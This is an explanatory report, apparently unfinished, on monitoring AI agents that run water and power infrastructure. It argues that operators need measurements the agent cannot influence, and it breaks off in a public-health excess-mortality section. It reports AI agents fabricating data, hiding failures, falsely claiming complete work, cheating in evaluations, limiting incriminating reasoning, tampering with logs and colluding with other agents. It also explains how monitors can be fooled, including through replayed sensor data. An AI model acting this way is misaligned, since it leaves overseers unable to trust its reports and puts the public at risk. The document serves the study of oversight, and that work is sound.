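# Independent observation channels for monitoring AI agents in critical infrastructure

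## AI agents in critical infrastructure and how they are monitored today

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger people or halt an economy. It includes drinking water, electricity, telecommunications, hospitals, transport and, increasingly, the cloud computing services that the others depend on. Some organisations that run these systems now use AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools or equipment to carry out a task with limited human direction. An agent may decide how much chlorine goes into a town's water, for example, or read outage reports and pick out the ones that should concern a grid engineer.

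The people in charge of an AI agent get much of their information about its work from the agent's own logs and summaries. An independent observation channel can check this information. An observation channel is the complete path from an event in the world to the person or system that judges it, including the sensor, network, storage and display. It is independent if the agent cannot influence it and it does not fail for the same reasons as the channel it checks. Public health officials have long relied on similar checks, comparing reported figures with separate data on what happened to people. Whether a water or power company already has such channels depends on how its equipment transmits data.

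### From sensor to screen

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switchgear. A mistake in OT can therefore have physical effects, like opening a valve. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies as guidance, sorts this equipment by the Purdue Model, a widely used map of industrial networks. It runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5.

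Water leaving a treatment plant must contain a little chlorine to kill germs on its way through the pipes, so the plant measures the chlorine at the outlet. For example, an analyser on the outlet pipe (level 0) might measure 0.80 milligrams per litre. It sends this reading as an electric current, which for industrial sensors commonly ranges from 4 to 20 milliamps. If the analyser covers 0 to 5 mg/L, the current is 4 + 16 × 0.80/5 = 6.56 milliamps. A programmable logic controller (level 1), a small rugged computer near the pumps, converts the current back to 0.80 mg/L and compares it with the setpoint, the target value. It then speeds up or slows down the dosing pump.

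The supervisory system (level 2), or SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the controller. It collects readings from many controllers, raises an alarm when one goes out of range, and sends new setpoints down. A database called the historian (level 3) stores the readings with their times. The operator sees 0.80 on a screen, as a live number from SCADA or as a point on a trend line from the historian.

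The analyser, controller, SCADA system, historian and screen all hold the same reading, but only the analyser measured it. Suppose a technician sets up the controller for an analyser that covers 0 to 10 mg/L, when the installed one covers 0 to 5 mg/L. The controller then converts the same 6.56 milliamp signal to 1.60 mg/L, twice the true value, and SCADA, the historian and the screen all show the wrong figure. The controller cuts the dose because the reading is above its setpoint.

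An AI agent can connect at any of these levels. According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the OT network exports.

### What agents do in water and power

K-water, South Korea's state water corporation, runs a treatment plant at Hwaseong where AI controls the equipment directly. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) lists eight processes under autonomous control, from the intake valves to the ozone treatment. The system learned from one to three years of operating data. Every one to five minutes, it takes in live measurements, makes new predictions and adjusts valves, dosing rates and equipment schedules. To set the chlorine injection rate, it predicts how long water will stay in the basin and how much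 chlorine will evaporate, based on the temperature, the current injection rate and the chlorine remaining in the mixing and sedimentation basins. To run the pumps, it forecasts demand, works out the lowest pressure the reservoirs need and picks the combination of pumps that uses the least power. Shin reports that human operators took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality.

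The models are conventional machine learning, such as random forests, which predict a number from a table of other numbers and don't generate text. They still take actions with little human direction. According to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the plant has a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day and 25 employees, and human involvement in setting the chemical injection rates is minimal.

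Published results from Hwaseong are a little hard to compare. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, dates operations from 2022 and reports a 14% cut in chemical use. The World Economic Forum's award citation, reproduced in Aquatech's *Korea K-water collaborates with OpenAI for water management plan*, gives 19%, and Shin's slides credit early work at the plant with 4%. These figures may cover different periods or chemicals. It is also unclear how far the system has spread, since Shin counts 43 plants as established, while Blue Dot Network treats the savings from 43 plants as a projection. More notably, none of the seven headline figures in the Blue Dot case study measures the water itself. They cover power, chemicals, response time, labour, maintenance costs, operational efficiency and carbon.

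The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses AI agents in an advisory role. Its engineers read reports of lines and transformers out of service, look for keywords and calculate how each outage could affect the network. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes a trial of Genie, software from OATI that includes an agent for the keyword search. OATI divided the work among many small agents so that people could check each one's results separately. The plan was to test the agents one at a time, then in parallel, and then add them step by step to the outage management software. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that CAISO shared its deployment experience at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal. OATI sells Genie, so its account calls for some caution.

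Many other uses are further removed from the equipment. DC Water, the utility for Washington, DC, has agents that contact people on a list and follow up, according to the American Water Works Association's *An AI series* (2026). Power companies use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, according to Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). Suppliers are moving towards AI that controls equipment. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product for chemical dosing, pumping and aeration that is first trained on the plant's past data and then learns by trial and reward. The supplier Xylem Vue recommends starting with AI that gives advice and automating more as trust grows, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations*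 (2026). A water industry guidebook on where agents work and where to avoid them is due in January 2027, according to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*.

An agent can control equipment directly or advise a person who decides whether to act. The software at Hwaseong changes the dose itself. At CAISO, an engineer has to act on what the software found, so a mistake does no harm until somebody accepts it. But an engineer who reads extracted keywords instead of the reports cannot notice a line that the agent left out. Advice therefore raises much the same monitoring problem as control, because the human relies on information the agent wrote.

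### A utility for 50,000 people

A hypothetical water utility serves 50,000 people and sends out about 15 million litres a day, which takes 30 kilograms of chlorine at a dose of 2 milligrams per litre. An AI agent sets the chlorine dose and the pump schedule, as at Hwaseong, but this agent also contains a language model and writes the hourly log that operators read. A normal entry might read: "14:00. Outlet chlorine 0.80 mg/L, on target. Dose unchanged. Pump 2 off during peak electricity rates. No action needed."

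The agent reads live values from SCADA and sends setpoints back through it. It also has an account on the historian. Analysers produce meaningless readings during cleaning and maintenance, and the agent marks these as faulty and fills the gaps with estimates, a job operators used to do.

| Data | Where it comes from | Can the agent write or alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly log | The agent composes it | Yes, every word |
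| Dose and pump commands | The agent sends them; SCADA keeps a record | It writes the commands but cannot edit the record |
| Live outlet chlorine | Analyser, controller and SCADA | It cannot edit the reading, though its dose changes the chlorine itself |
| Stored outlet chlorine | Historian | Yes, through its correction account |
| Trend lines on the operators' screen | Historian | Yes, by changing the stored values |
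| Chlorine deliveries | The supplier's invoices | No |
| Electricity use | The power company's meter | No |
| Chlorine at customers' taps | A technician takes samples and an outside laboratory tests them | No |
| Complaints about taste or smell | Call-centre staff write them down | No |

A self-report is any information that the monitored agent writes, selects, filters or could alter. The stored chlorine readings are a self-report even if the agent has never changed one, because nobody looking at the trend line can tell whether it has. An operator who doubts the hourly log and checks it against yesterday's trend is comparing one self-report with another. The live number on the SCADA screen is better evidence, as long as somebody is looking at it at the relevant time.

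### Logs, transcripts, dashboards and detectors

Today, operators of AI agents mostly monitor the agent itself. An action log lists each command with its time, target and result. A transcript records everything a language-model agent took in and produced, including its intermediate reasoning and calls to other software. A dashboard summarizes these records in charts and status lights. Some operators also run automated failure detection.

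The simplest monitoring method is a fixed rule, such as an alarm if the dose exceeds 4 mg/L. Statistical process control sets the limits from past data instead. If the dose has averaged 2.0 mg/L with a standard deviation of 0.1, a common choice is to flag anything more than three standard deviations from the average, which is below 1.7 or above 2.3 mg/L. A newer method gives the agent's transcript to a second language model and asks it to judge whether the agent did something wrong.

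These tools catch some faults well. If the agent suddenly doubles the dose, the statistical detector flags it within minutes. But suppose heavy rain washes organic matter into the river. Organic matter uses up chlorine, so the plant needs a higher dose. If the agent leaves the dose at 2.0, the chlorine at the taps falls, but the detector raises no alarm because 2.0 is exactly the average dose.

CISA and its partners give a similar worked example of monitoring, for a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. They recommend statistical process control on its predictions, dashboards that operators can see alongside their usual screens, a timestamped audit trail of inputs and outputs, and regular attempts to break the system. The example doesn't include checking the predictions against actual breakdowns. Elsewhere in the same guidance, a fictional business case for a generator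 sets a target of 25% less downtime, but the target is used to judge whether the purchase paid off.

Even the records of an agent's own behaviour are often poor. An expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct which data an AI system had used, what it did and why. Where complete transcripts exist, they are long and repetitive, and an agent can act faster than a person can read. Records also need protection from the agent. The Australian government requires its agencies to monitor individual agents continuously, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor* gives the example of staff closely watching an agent that has been told not to delete emails or audit logs, to make sure it doesn't.

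### What NIST found when it asked practitioners

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the fullest official survey of this kind of monitoring. It combines a literature review with three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. (The report gives the total as "over 250", although these counts add up to 216.) The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed citations and took suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

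The result is a catalogue of problems and opinions, with no test of whether any monitoring method works. It sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The applications to the water utility are added here:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended? The utility could compare the chlorine level the agent predicted with the level the analyser measured.
- Operational: does it keep up a consistent service across its infrastructure? The agent's server has to answer on time, every hour.
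- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and is its output good? Operators should be able to follow the hourly log.
- Security: is it safe from attack and misuse? An outsider might slip instructions into a document that the agent reads.
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant rules? The dose has to stay within legal limits.
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? For a water utility, that would have to include whether people stay healthy.

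The last category, large-scale impacts, fits poorly with the document's scope. "For tractability", Rao and colleagues measure only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. The category therefore covers large-scale impacts only as properties of the system. At the utility, the outlet analyser is probably in scope as one of those components. It is doubtful that chlorine at a tap across town is in scope, and the number of people with stomach illness is not.

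That choice has a fair justification. The document is particularly relevant to general-purpose generative AI, and for a chatbot with millions of users, nobody knows which social statistic to watch or how much of a change to attribute to the chatbot. Workshop participants complained that they had no high-quality ground truth (data known to be correct) to compare outputs with. According to one paper in the review, such data is often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment. Another raises the question of how incident reports could capture a harm that is spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them.

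A water utility is much better placed to get the ground truth that the workshop participants lacked. It has a narrow task and a known population, and a technician with a cheap test kit can measure the chlorine at a tap in a few minutes. Water samples can also show a widespread harm, such as slightly too little chlorine for 50,000 people, even if no customer notices it. A scope that makes sense for a general survey of AI monitoring therefore leaves out some of the best evidence that infrastructure operators have. Several participants raised a related concern, the "streetlight effect", which is the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

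### The two sets of joint guidance

Other government agencies have gone further than NIST in recommending outside checks, though their recommendations are brief. The OT guidance that CISA and its partners published on December 3, 2025 has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in OT at all, set up governance, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and agents, all of which it treats cautiously. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Choosing a chlorine dose seems to be a safety decision, and if so, the invented utility is already doing something the agencies advise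 against. Hwaseong uses no language model for dosing, but its minimal human involvement seems to go against the advice on active control.

The guidance mentions alternative sensors in two places. Because staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills, the agencies suggest training them to check the AI's output against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. The agencies also note that when AI actively updates control logic, an alternative sensor's output can serve as a point at which a human steps in.

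To follow this advice, the utility could have a technician test the outlet water by hand once a shift. If the hourly log shows 0.80 mg/L and the test kit shows 0.40, the operators take over the dosing and look for the cause. The advice is good and would catch the wrongly scaled controller described earlier. But neither passage specifies how often to compare the readings, how large a difference should count, or how to tell whether the alternative sensor is also within the AI's reach. For example, a second analyser that feeds the same historian would satisfy the wording.

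The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published the other guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on May 1, 2026, with CISA and four other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This guidance deals mainly with agents that run on language models in IT environments, and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in OT. Its general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would again rule out the chlorine dose.

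It is more specific about monitoring than the earlier text. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "multiple independent monitoring systems that cross-validate agent reports and system logs". They also recommend giving agents no write access to logs, requiring a human to approve any request to delete a log, and using detectors for mismatches between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. Part of the reason is that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they can do. The utility could adopt one of these measures right away by removing the agent's account on the historian. The stored readings would then no longer be a self-report, except for any the agent had already changed.

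However, the guidance does not define "independent", and its examples stay mostly inside the computer system. It describes an agent's outputs as "some of the few concrete data points available" for monitoring behaviour. This overlooks the laboratory's tap samples, the electricity meter and the chlorine invoices at the utility, though it may be true of an agent that sorts email. The agencies also suggest redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, but two agents that read the same historian could agree every time and both miss a controller that doubles the chlorine reading.

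## Why an agent's own reports are not enough

Two documents that depend on the same agent can agree and both be wrong, just as two agents that read the same data historian can. Before the utility's operators use one record to check another, they need to know which records the agent can influence. These include some that carry a person's name or come from a sensor.

### Influence and authorship

Self-reports include records that the agent selects, filters or could alter, as well as those it writes, regardless of whose name is on them. A practical test is whether the agent could change the record while the facts stay the same. Suppose the water leaving the plant contains 0.40 mg/L of chlorine. The hourly log is a self-report because the agent could still write 0.80 in it. The agent's dosing also affects the live SCADA display, but the display is not a self-report because the agent could make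 it show 0.80 only by raising the chlorine to 0.80. Formally, if X is the true chlorine level, A the agent's action and R the record, then R is a self-report about X if P(R | X, A) changes with A while X stays the same.

A sensor reading is still a self-report if the operator gets it through the agent's software. For example, an operator at home might ask the agent for the current outlet reading, which the agent fetches from SCADA. Although the analyser takes the measurement, the observation channel includes every step from the water to the person, and the agent handles the last one. It could fetch an old value or leave out a warning that the analyser needs cleaning. The operator can avoid this without a new sensor by opening the SCADA screen.

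The agent might also set up a dashboard that draws its figures live from SCADA. This dashboard is still a self-report because the agent chose which figures to display, even though it cannot alter them. If chlorine was at 0.80 mg/L for 23 hours and 0.10 for one, a main tile showing the 24-hour average would read 0.77, which is correct but hides an hour in which the water had little protection. The dashboard stops being a self-report if a person reviews the settings, adds a tile for the day's lowest reading and removes the agent's permission to change the settings.

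A human summary can be a self-report too. If the shift supervisor writes a monthly report for the utility's board from the agent's hourly logs, every chlorine figure taken from those logs still comes from the agent. Any hand test results the supervisor adds don't depend on the agent. It is therefore better to apply the label "self-report" to individual claims than to whole documents.

SCADA's record of dose commands is perhaps the hardest to classify, because whether a record counts as a self-report depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. The agent cannot edit this record, so it is good evidence of what the agent commanded. It is much weaker evidence of how much chlorine went into the water, because a faulty pump can deliver nothing when the agent commands 2.0 mg/L.

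### The argument in three premises

The case against monitoring by self-report alone runs as follows:

1. The agent can influence the report.
2. Error, training pressure or an intruder can push the report and reality apart.
3. The gap may be invisible within the report.

If all of this holds, people who see only the agent's report cannot put an upper limit on how often something goes wrong without their knowing.

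An agent can, by definition, influence its own report, and a gap between the report and what happened is only sometimes visible. If the log lists a dose of 2 mg/L, an output of 15 million litres and 20 kilograms of chlorine used, a careful reader can work out that the chlorine figure should be 30 kilograms and start looking for the mistake. But the wrongly scaled controller described earlier doubles the reading everywhere it appears, so the figures in the log still agree with each other.

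This prevents the operators from using the log to set an upper limit on the rate of hidden failure. Let f be the share of hours in which chlorine is too low, and let s be the log's sensitivity, the share of those hours that it flags. Ignoring false alarms, the log flags a share q = f × s of all hours, and the rate of hidden failure is f × (1 − s), which equals q × (1 − s)/s. Suppose the log flags 7 hours in a month of 720. It missed less than one hour if its sensitivity is 0.9, but 63 hours if its sensitivity is 0.1. The operators can count the flagged hours, but they cannot work out s from the log. Even a month with no flags could mean either that chlorine was never too low or that the log never flags anything.

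A small number of independent tests can put an upper limit on the rate of failures missing from the agent's log, which the log alone cannot do. Suppose a technician tests the outlet water by hand at 60 randomly chosen hours that the agent cannot predict, and finds no low chlorine that the log missed. If hidden failures occurred in 5% of hours, the chance of 60 clean tests in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The utility can then be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%, though this is a loose limit that still allows up to 36 bad hours a month.

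The argument holds even if agents' reports are usually accurate. Operators who had only an agent's log couldn't tell that it was accurate, even if it was correct every hour of the year. How much they should worry depends on how often agents' reports are wrong in practice.

### Three Mile Island and Stuxnet

Control rooms had this problem long before AI agents. On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. The light that operators relied on showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether it had closed (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). The plant had installed the light because the same type of valve had stuck open a year earlier.

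Operators stopped the leak about two hours and 22 minutes later by closing another valve, according to BTW Media. Before then, an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure all pointed to a leak. But no instrument directly showed the leaking valve's position or the amount of coolant left, and the operators cut back the emergency water supply. The President's Commission also blames poor training and operator mistakes for turning a minor incident into a major accident, so the light was one of several causes.

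"Dose unchanged" in the utility's log has the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island, because it can be true of the agent's command while the dosing pump is drawing in air. Three Mile Island also shows that independent evidence is not enough by itself, since the control room had plenty of it but it didn't help until someone put it together.

Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, was designed to mislead the plant's operators, which nobody at Three Mile Island was trying to do. The Natanz plant used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that break easily. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the attack code placed itself between the sensors and the controller's normal program. The code waited for a particular combination of conditions, recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. The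 replayed readings made the plant appear to be running normally on the operators' screens, and the automatic alarms stayed quiet because they used the same readings.

If an intruder did this to the utility's chlorine analyser, the agent would read and log 0.80 mg/L while chlorine at the taps was low. The log would be false even though the agent had recorded its reading correctly, and taking away the agent's write access would not help. Someone would have to measure the chlorine independently of the analyser.

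The other way to detect the sabotage at Natanz was to count broken machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem in one section of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010, which directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. It isn't certain that the replay of false signals was running during those losses, but a false signal on a screen cannot hide a broken centrifuge. However, up to 10% of the machines failed each year anyway, which must have made sabotage harder to recognise.

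### AI agents that report work they did not do

AI agents also make many ordinary mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models on qualities such as whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task and whether it copes when a tool fails, which will happen many times to an agent that runs all year without a break. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

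A language model can also describe work that it never did, which an indicator light cannot do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes an office task in which agents had to extract data from pictures of bills. Human workers found this trivial, but the agents struggled to read the pictures, made up the data and carried on. The utility's agent does a worryingly similar job when it fills gaps in the chlorine record with estimates.

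Some researchers create such obstacles on purpose. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), researchers disabled the tools an agent needed to read a file, or supplied a file that lacked the necessary information, and agents hid the problem and reported success. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents on tasks that were long but possible. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted defects for the agents to find. They ran most models 20 times on each job, and all the files fit within each model's context window. The team counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it, and compared the agent's final report with the files it had covered.

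| What happened | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent skipped files and reported a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In more than half of all runs, the report was misleading about how much the agent had covered. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their readers knew to look again. More capable models were no more candid about incomplete work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents in general.

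The best figures for everyday work come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents and checked each claim against the agent's own records. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted those records or went beyond what they could support. The share containing a false claim may be lower, since an unsupported claim can still be true.

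Yang and colleagues studied claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. Many of these claims followed real work and checks. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the requested update never arrived. Another agent reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version. A monitor that checked only whether the service was running would have missed the error too, so monitors need to measure the specific outcome the agent claims.

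Of the user-reported failures that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies, 10.3% involve an agent misreporting its actions and 3.2% involve an agent misreporting the state of the system it works in. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misreport per task, and they leave out every false report that the user believed.

The quality of this evidence varies. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research papers, cites an earlier benchmark in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid results. It also warns that nearly all such evidence rests on expert review or on a single AI judge. Smyth and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the reports but measured file coverage directly from the transcripts. None of these studies involved a water plant. An hourly log covers the same few quantities every time, so the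 utility's agent may well misreport less often than a coding agent, but the coding studies don't show how much less.

### Goodhart's law

Training can produce false reports even when nobody wants them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A measure is useful because it normally rises and falls with something people care about. Once people reward the measure, they also reward changes that raise it without improving what they care about.

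During training, a person or a program grades a language model's attempts at tasks, and behaviour that earned high grades becomes more common. If the grader sees little beyond the final report, the grade reflects how finished the work looks. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this is harmless on easy tasks, where an agent can do the work about as easily as claim it. On hard or tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it, and a report that admits a gap might get a lower grade than one that hides it. They didn't test this explanation, but they point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. Another explanation they offer is that the agent could finish every task it met in training, so the grades never separated finishing from claiming to have finished, and the difference appeared only when the agent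 met harder work.

The same thing could happen at the utility. Suppose the supplier trains the agent further at the plant and rewards it for each hour in which the historian shows chlorine on target. The agent can increase its reward by dosing better, or by marking low readings as analyser faults and filling the gaps with 0.80. If chlorine is low in 36 of the month's 720 hours, accurate records show 95% of hours on target, while records with all the low readings replaced show 100%. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because some versions of the agent will happen to mark more low readings as faults than others do, and the training will favour those versions.

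Evaluators of AI models have run into Goodhart's law in their own tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing hacking skills by hiding a string of characters in a simulated computer system, with rules on how a model may look for it. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or probing the scoring software. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

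On the hardest tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Cheating can greatly change METR's estimate of the task length, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

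Developers have made progress on this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it completed a task. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of the previous version, Fable 5, which gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

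Yet Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5, and its reports were misleading in 40 of 100 runs. The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right. But a utility that read only the 4.6% figure would be very optimistic about how the model handles a long review. A low rate on one task is weak evidence about another, and chlorine dosing differs greatly from both tasks. OpenAI itself cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

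### What reports, reasoning traces and tamper-evident logs add

An agent's reports are still useful. They cost almost nothing, and 720 log entries a month are far more than a technician could write by hand. A tap sample with too little chlorine doesn't reveal the cause, while the log records what the agent did each hour and what it took the chlorine level to be. Most of what agents report is also probably true. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 273 of their 435 reports. The utility should use outside measurements to detect problems, and then use the log to work out the causes.

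Comparing reports with more detailed records also catches many errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's transcript. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. However, the detector checks reports only against the transcript, so if the transcript contains a false reading from a wrongly scaled controller, a report that repeats the reading passes.

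A reasoning trace, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it acts, can reveal things that the final report leaves out. AISI saw models consider whether an action would count as cheating and then take it. Anyone who read those traces would have caught them. But the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, controls how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the cheating action.

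Reasoning traces may also be getting less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors, although mostly in tests where people had told it to try. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it has tested at controlling reasoning text, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An incriminating trace is still valuable, but a clean one is less reassuring, especially if the agent has learned that somebody reads its traces.

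Tamper-evident logs are designed to reveal later changes to a record. They commonly use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of text, which changes completely if a single character of the text does. The logging software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash (hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)). If someone edits the 14:00 entry the next day, its hash and all later ones no longer match. An intruder with full access could recalculate the whole chain of hashes, so the utility should also send each new hash to a computer that the agent cannot reach.

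The main benefit of a tamper-evident log is that the agent cannot change an entry later without detection. When the laboratory's tap results arrive two days later, the utility can compare them with what the agent originally wrote. But the hash cannot show whether the entry was accurate. If the outlet chlorine was 0.40 mg/L at 14:00 and the agent wrote 0.80, the log preserves 0.80 and proves only that it is unaltered. A tamper-evident log at Three Mile Island would have preserved the signal to close the valve, and one at Natanz would have preserved the replayed readings. A hash also cannot reveal an event that the agent never logged.

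An incident in July 2026 shows both the value and the limits of tamper-evident logs. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and the agents were supposed to run in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation*, reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring system would accept their cheats. *The agents used better integrity primitives* reports that the outside investigators had transcripts without times for individual actions and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. With a timestamped, tamper-evident log, they could have checked for later changes themselves. But Smyth and colleagues note that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts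 contained tool calls that the agents had faked. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, because it also preserves any fake calls that an agent writes into its transcript while it works.

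## How public health checks reported figures against independent data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, most governments published a running count of deaths from the disease. As with an agent's log, nobody could tell from the counts alone how many deaths were missing. But many countries also register every death, whatever its cause, so researchers could check the counts against those records.

### Why case reports miss cases

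A COVID-19 death usually entered the official count only after someone tested the patient, a doctor named the disease as the cause, a clinic sent in a report and an authority published the total. Each step can miss some deaths, and the losses compound. Suppose 1,000 people die of a disease, 60% of them had a test, doctors name the disease in 80% of those cases, and clinics report 90% of the deaths doctors attribute to it. The official count would be 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 432, even if everyone reported honestly.

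Reported COVID-19 deaths also depend on how each country defines them, and Neumayer and Plümper (2022) describe widely differing rules in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*. Some countries counted only people who had tested positive before they died, which misses many deaths where tests are scarce. Some appear to have left out deaths outside hospitals. Others counted only people who died within three or four weeks of a positive test, which misses people who died of COVID-19 after the cutoff but can include people who would have died anyway.

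An authority may also prefer a low number. Neumayer and Plümper argue that all governments want their containment policies to look successful, but that democracies have less opportunity to manipulate the figures because they usually have health institutions that report independently and a press that looks for irregularities. An authority can get a low count without inventing figures by using a narrow definition of what it counts. The utility's agent could do much the same by marking low chlorine readings as analyser faults, without falsifying any of the readings it kept.

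Using data from 134 countries, Karlinsky and Shayo (2026) estimate in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis* that 45% to 55% of governments misreported COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly always downwards. Together the countries reported 5.08 million deaths, against an estimated 12.47 million. Karlinsky and Shayo conclude that a lack of capacity to diagnose and report deaths cannot explain most of the gap. Misreporting was worse in countries that held elections during the period and in countries where governments faced fewer checks on their power.

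These are correlations, and Phelan (2026) notes in *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions* that the two researchers did not claim causation. They also allow that the explanation may be innocent, since officials in some countries may record a COVID-19 death only when they are certain of the cause.

The reporting authority is a much closer parallel to the AI agent than the virus is, because a government both chose the containment measures and published the figures people used to judge them. The utility's agent likewise sets the chlorine dose and writes the log used to check whether the dose was right.

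### Excess mortality, step by step

Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected under normal conditions. The registry office only has to count deaths, so no one needs to test patients or decide what killed them. Families and doctors report deaths for reasons that have little to do with the pandemic, such as burial and inheritance.

The calculation starts with a baseline, the number of deaths expected if nothing unusual had happened. Suppose a region registered 950, 960, 970, 980 and 990 deaths in the same month of the past five years. The simplest baseline is the average, 970. But deaths have been rising by 10 a year, perhaps because the population is ageing, so extending a straight line through the five figures to this year gives a better baseline of 1,000.

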